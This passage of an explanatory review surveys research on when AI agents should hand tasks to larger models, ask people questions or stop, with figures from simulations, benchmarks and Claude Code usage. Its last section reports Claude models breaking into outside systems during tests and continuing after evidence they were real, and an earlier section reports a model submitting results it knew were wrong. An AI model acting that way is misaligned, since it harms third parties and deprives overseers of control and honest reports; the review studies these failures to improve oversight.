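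The formula is flawed because it compares handing over now only with finishing the whole answer. The small model could instead take one more step, for a penalty of only 0.002, and then decide with better information. In the simulation, a small model following the formula handed over 62% of the questions after the first signal. Shaikh therefore also calculated the best thresholds by working backward from the last step. They stay between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and rise to 75% only at the end, when there is nothing to gain by waiting.

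| Policy in the simulation | Right answers | Computing and handover cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Formula above | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 |
| Best thresholds | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The combination beats the larger model only because the simulation gives the larger model the same 90% chance on every question, including the hardest, so, as Shaikh points out, the margin means little. A much cruder rule, which hands over at the first sufficiently bad signal, came close to the combination, with 95.6% right at a cost of 0.118.

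Shaikh's test on real models was narrower and used a simpler rule. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B attempted 257 short programming tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter version took over whenever the estimated chance of success fell below a fixed 50%. The estimate came from running averages of the small model's confidence in the word fragments it produced. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%. The larger model took over on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer.

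Handing over 37% of the tasks at random would have solved about 69%, so more than half of the improvement came simply from using the larger model more. Still, the rule did choose better than chance, and it was efficient. A system that let the small model finish before deciding needed 41% more word fragments than the small model alone to reach 75%, while the early handover needed 2% fewer. (These totals count a fragment from the larger model as no more expensive than one from the smaller, so the early handover would cost more than the small model alone in practice.)

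The saving depends on handing the task over early, when the evidence is still weak. At the start of an answer, the estimate was no better than chance at predicting success or failure. By the end, it could correctly rank a success above a failure about 76% of the time. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, and for those the only useful fallback would have been asking a person or admitting failure.

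### Why confident mistakes defeat the rule

A wrong estimate of success can lead the system to a wrong decision. Shaikh proves that, at the formula's threshold, the average extra cost is at most *L* times the average error in the estimate. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of being right at the last step, but the system estimates 80%. That is above the 75% threshold, so the small model answers, at an expected cost of 0.70. Handing over would have cost 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. An estimate of 70% would also have been far too high, but it would have done no harm, because the small model hands over when the estimate is below the threshold.

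To test what happens when a model is confidently wrong, Shaikh gave some of the simulated failures the same signals as successes. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help.

Shaikh concludes that developers should improve calibration before they refine the decision rule. That would fix a model whose estimates are consistently too high, since a developer can compare them with its results and lower them. But it would not fix the simulated failures, which make up 12% of all questions and look exactly like the 60% that succeed. A perfectly calibrated estimate for the combined group would be 60/72, or 83%, which is still above 75%, so the small model would go on answering every question in the group. The system needs a different kind of evidence to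 separate the failures from the successes, and Shaikh suggests checking whether other models agree with the answer.

### Searching, asking or doing something else

Unlike a second model, a person isn't always available. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study an agent that lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. The fact may be in the company's old orders. In each period, the agent can search the records or do other work on its task. It can also send the person a question at any point, but the person is only sometimes there to answer.

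Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the date is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After each failure, the next search's chance falls, first to 21%, then to 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. The first determines when it should send its question. The second determines when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. If *s* is the chance that the next search succeeds, searching while waiting is worthwhile when

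*s* × (cost of the person's answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search.

Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of waiting and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. The agent should then search as long as 3*s* > 0.1, so it gives up after five failures. When it should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person with a notification. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the penalty is 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

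Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be right to ask its question without delay even when it has other work to do. The table gives the expected costs in an example where the date has a 50% chance of being in the records, one search shows whether it is there, and a notification costs 1.

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

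An agent with nothing else to do should check the records first, because it would otherwise sit idle while waiting for a reply. If the agent has other work left, it should ask the person first, since it can do that work while it waits, whereas a search would delay it. Asking first is then still slightly better overall, even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A developer who judged agents by how rarely they interrupt people would wrongly prefer one that checks the records first.

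When several agents put questions to the same person, which one the person should answer first depends on all the others. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose missing fact is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing fact probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B's first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third.

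They tested a method that counts the delay each question causes other agents as part of that question's cost. GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers in sets of four purchases. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the method cost 11.2% less on average than one that treated each agent separately. Agents using it searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set, while those using the other method asked all four questions and never searched. The saving varied greatly among the ten sets, but the average was close to the 9.4% that the theory predicted. In the other three conditions, the saving was 2.5% or less.

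The theory assumes that the agent knows which fact is missing, never guesses, and can estimate its chance of finding the answer. In the experiment, a separate controller decided when to search or ask, and the agents only had to carry out each step. They always judged correctly whether a document settled the question. For many agents, the harder problem is noticing that they need to ask.

### Missed and needless questions

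Trinh and colleagues measured that ability on 300 tasks, each missing three to five facts. One database task, for example, is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but the request doesn't give a time limit. The agent can question a simulated person, played by Llama 3.3 70B, which supplies a missing fact if the question targets one and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent needs every missing fact to complete the task, and the researchers chose facts that nobody could reasonably guess.

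The table gives the share of gaps that each model never asked about, the share of its questions that targeted no gap, and the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Missed gaps | Needless questions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 47% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 61% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | 38% | 15% |
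| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 47% | 9% |

The four models that Trinh and colleagues studied most closely completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the missing information, so lack of ability was not the main obstacle. Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table. The figures for needless questions are also somewhat too high, because the simulated person rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague would answer, and supplies only one piece of missing information when a question asks for two.

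The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task and usually proceeded on a false assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task, but sometimes recognized a problem and did nothing about it. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, when it could have asked. Reasoning models behave similarly when they note a missing premise and then answer.

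### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3 32B's questions. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the agent's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of a task, the share of gaps the agent had asked about was also added to the reward. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

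Both copies missed fewer gaps, asked a smaller share of needless questions and completed more tasks of the kind they had trained on. They also improved on the other kind, though by less. This is encouraging, because training models to say "I don't know" has often carried over poorly to new subjects. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, and not just patterns specific to databases or software.

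Part of the gain may come from a general readiness to ask, which the reward encourages, rather than from better judgment about when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 plus 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55, while a needless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance *p* of hitting a gap satisfies 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), which is true above about 15%. A person who had to answer the questions would probably want a larger penalty for needless ones. Every task also contained several gaps, so a general readiness to ask would have helped in both domains. Tests on tasks with no gaps, where every question is needless, would show how much of the improvement is better judgment.

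*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a separate model trained to ask a clarifying question only when the answer should greatly reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. On airline tasks, which were outside its training domain, the model raised the success of several agents by 5.4%. Across all the agents tested, it added an average of 1.2 clarifying exchanges per task but only 0.3 steps, because an early answer often saved the agent many unnecessary steps. With Qwen3 32B as the agent, the average task fell from 24 steps to 19.5.

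Training of this kind needs someone to answer thousands of questions, so Trinh and colleagues used a language model. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that has no access to an expert during training and then has to decide when to hand over control in an environment that has changed. This setup is closer to the position of a developer who can't keep specialists on call for months, but the agent must learn when it needs help without seeing during training what help achieves.

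### Leaving the decision to an outside layer

A developer can have separate software decide when an agent needs help, without retraining the agent. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue that this software should estimate the *value of support*, the chance that help would materially improve the result. Estimating the agent's uncertainty isn't enough, because the person available to help may not know the answer either.

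They define a missed-support error as the agent acting alone when help would have improved its output. The aim is for the agent to ask for help as rarely as possible while keeping these errors to a chosen share of the cases where help is useful. They prove that the best policy is for the agent to ask whenever the value of support is above a threshold.

In practice, neither the value nor the threshold is available in advance, and the system finds out whether help would have been useful only when it asks. It therefore asks at random in some cases that it would otherwise leave to the agent. The procedure for each case is as follows:

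1. The agent produces an answer on its own, and the software scores how likely help is to improve it.
2. If the score is at or above the current threshold, the agent gets help. If not, it gets help with a small probability, such as 10%.
3. If the agent got help, the software checks whether the result improved, and uses the outcome to adjust the threshold and the scoring.

Suppose the target is to miss 20% of the useful cases and the step size is 0.015. When a randomly chosen case turns out to have needed help, the threshold drops by 0.015 × (0.9 − 0.2)/0.1 = 0.105, so the system asks more often. Dividing by 0.1 accounts for the fact that each such case represents about ten that the system never checked. When help proves useful in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises by only 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003. The two adjustments balance when the system misses about 20% of the useful cases. Kiyani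 and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays near the target even if the scores are poor, although the system then asks more often than necessary.

They tested this with three older models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and hard math problems. In the baseline, each model saw its own first answer and then decided whether to get help. Software that learned its scores from the text of the input asked for help less often than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and model, while missing needed help at the same rate. Using the model's stated confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than letting the model decide.

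The method needs feedback afterward on whether help improved the answer. In the experiments, the researchers could usually check against a known right answer. Elsewhere, a developer might count help as useful whenever it changed the agent's output, which is reasonable only if the help is reliable. The random checks also take up people's time, since a 10% rate means that a person would review one in ten of the cases that the software classifies as safe. Kiyani and colleagues' method makes a single decision about each completed answer, so it would need an extension to interrupt the customer-database agent halfway through its job.

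### How often Claude Code stops

Most of these experiments use simulated people, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

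When Claude Code stopped work on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), or get approval for an action (11%). Claude stopped more often on more complex tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

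The data can't settle that, because nobody recorded when Claude should have asked. But in 32% of interruptions, people said they were supplying missing technical context or correcting Claude, and Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions by asking first.

People also supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to intervene mainly when something is going wrong, which works only if they notice the problem in time or the agent tells them.

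### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Claude Code's users can usually reverse a bad edit. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But small risks add up over a long job. If each of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

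Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor a limited number of times. Standard learning methods try different actions and learn from the bad results, which doesn't work if the first bad result is irreversible. This agent instead tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, any method either keeps consulting the mentor forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, there is a method for which both the rate of questions and the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's fall toward zero over time.

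That is a strong argument for letting an agent ask often at first and less as it learns. But this approach doesn't help an agent that misjudges whether its actions can cause real harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines such a failure, after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown single pieces of evidence from one incident, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, when nobody was asking it to judge the evidence, the model's reasoning clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In replays, a reminder of the task's limits made the model stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between. So an instruction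 to stop and ask may also become less effective during a long job. The lack of a fallback may have contributed to another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 continued after it was unable to abort its task. It explains less about Mythos 5. In replays with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 wrote more often that its surroundings might be real, but was not noticeably less likely to continue. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and a better way to ask for help would probably not have stopped a model that was willing to take the risk.
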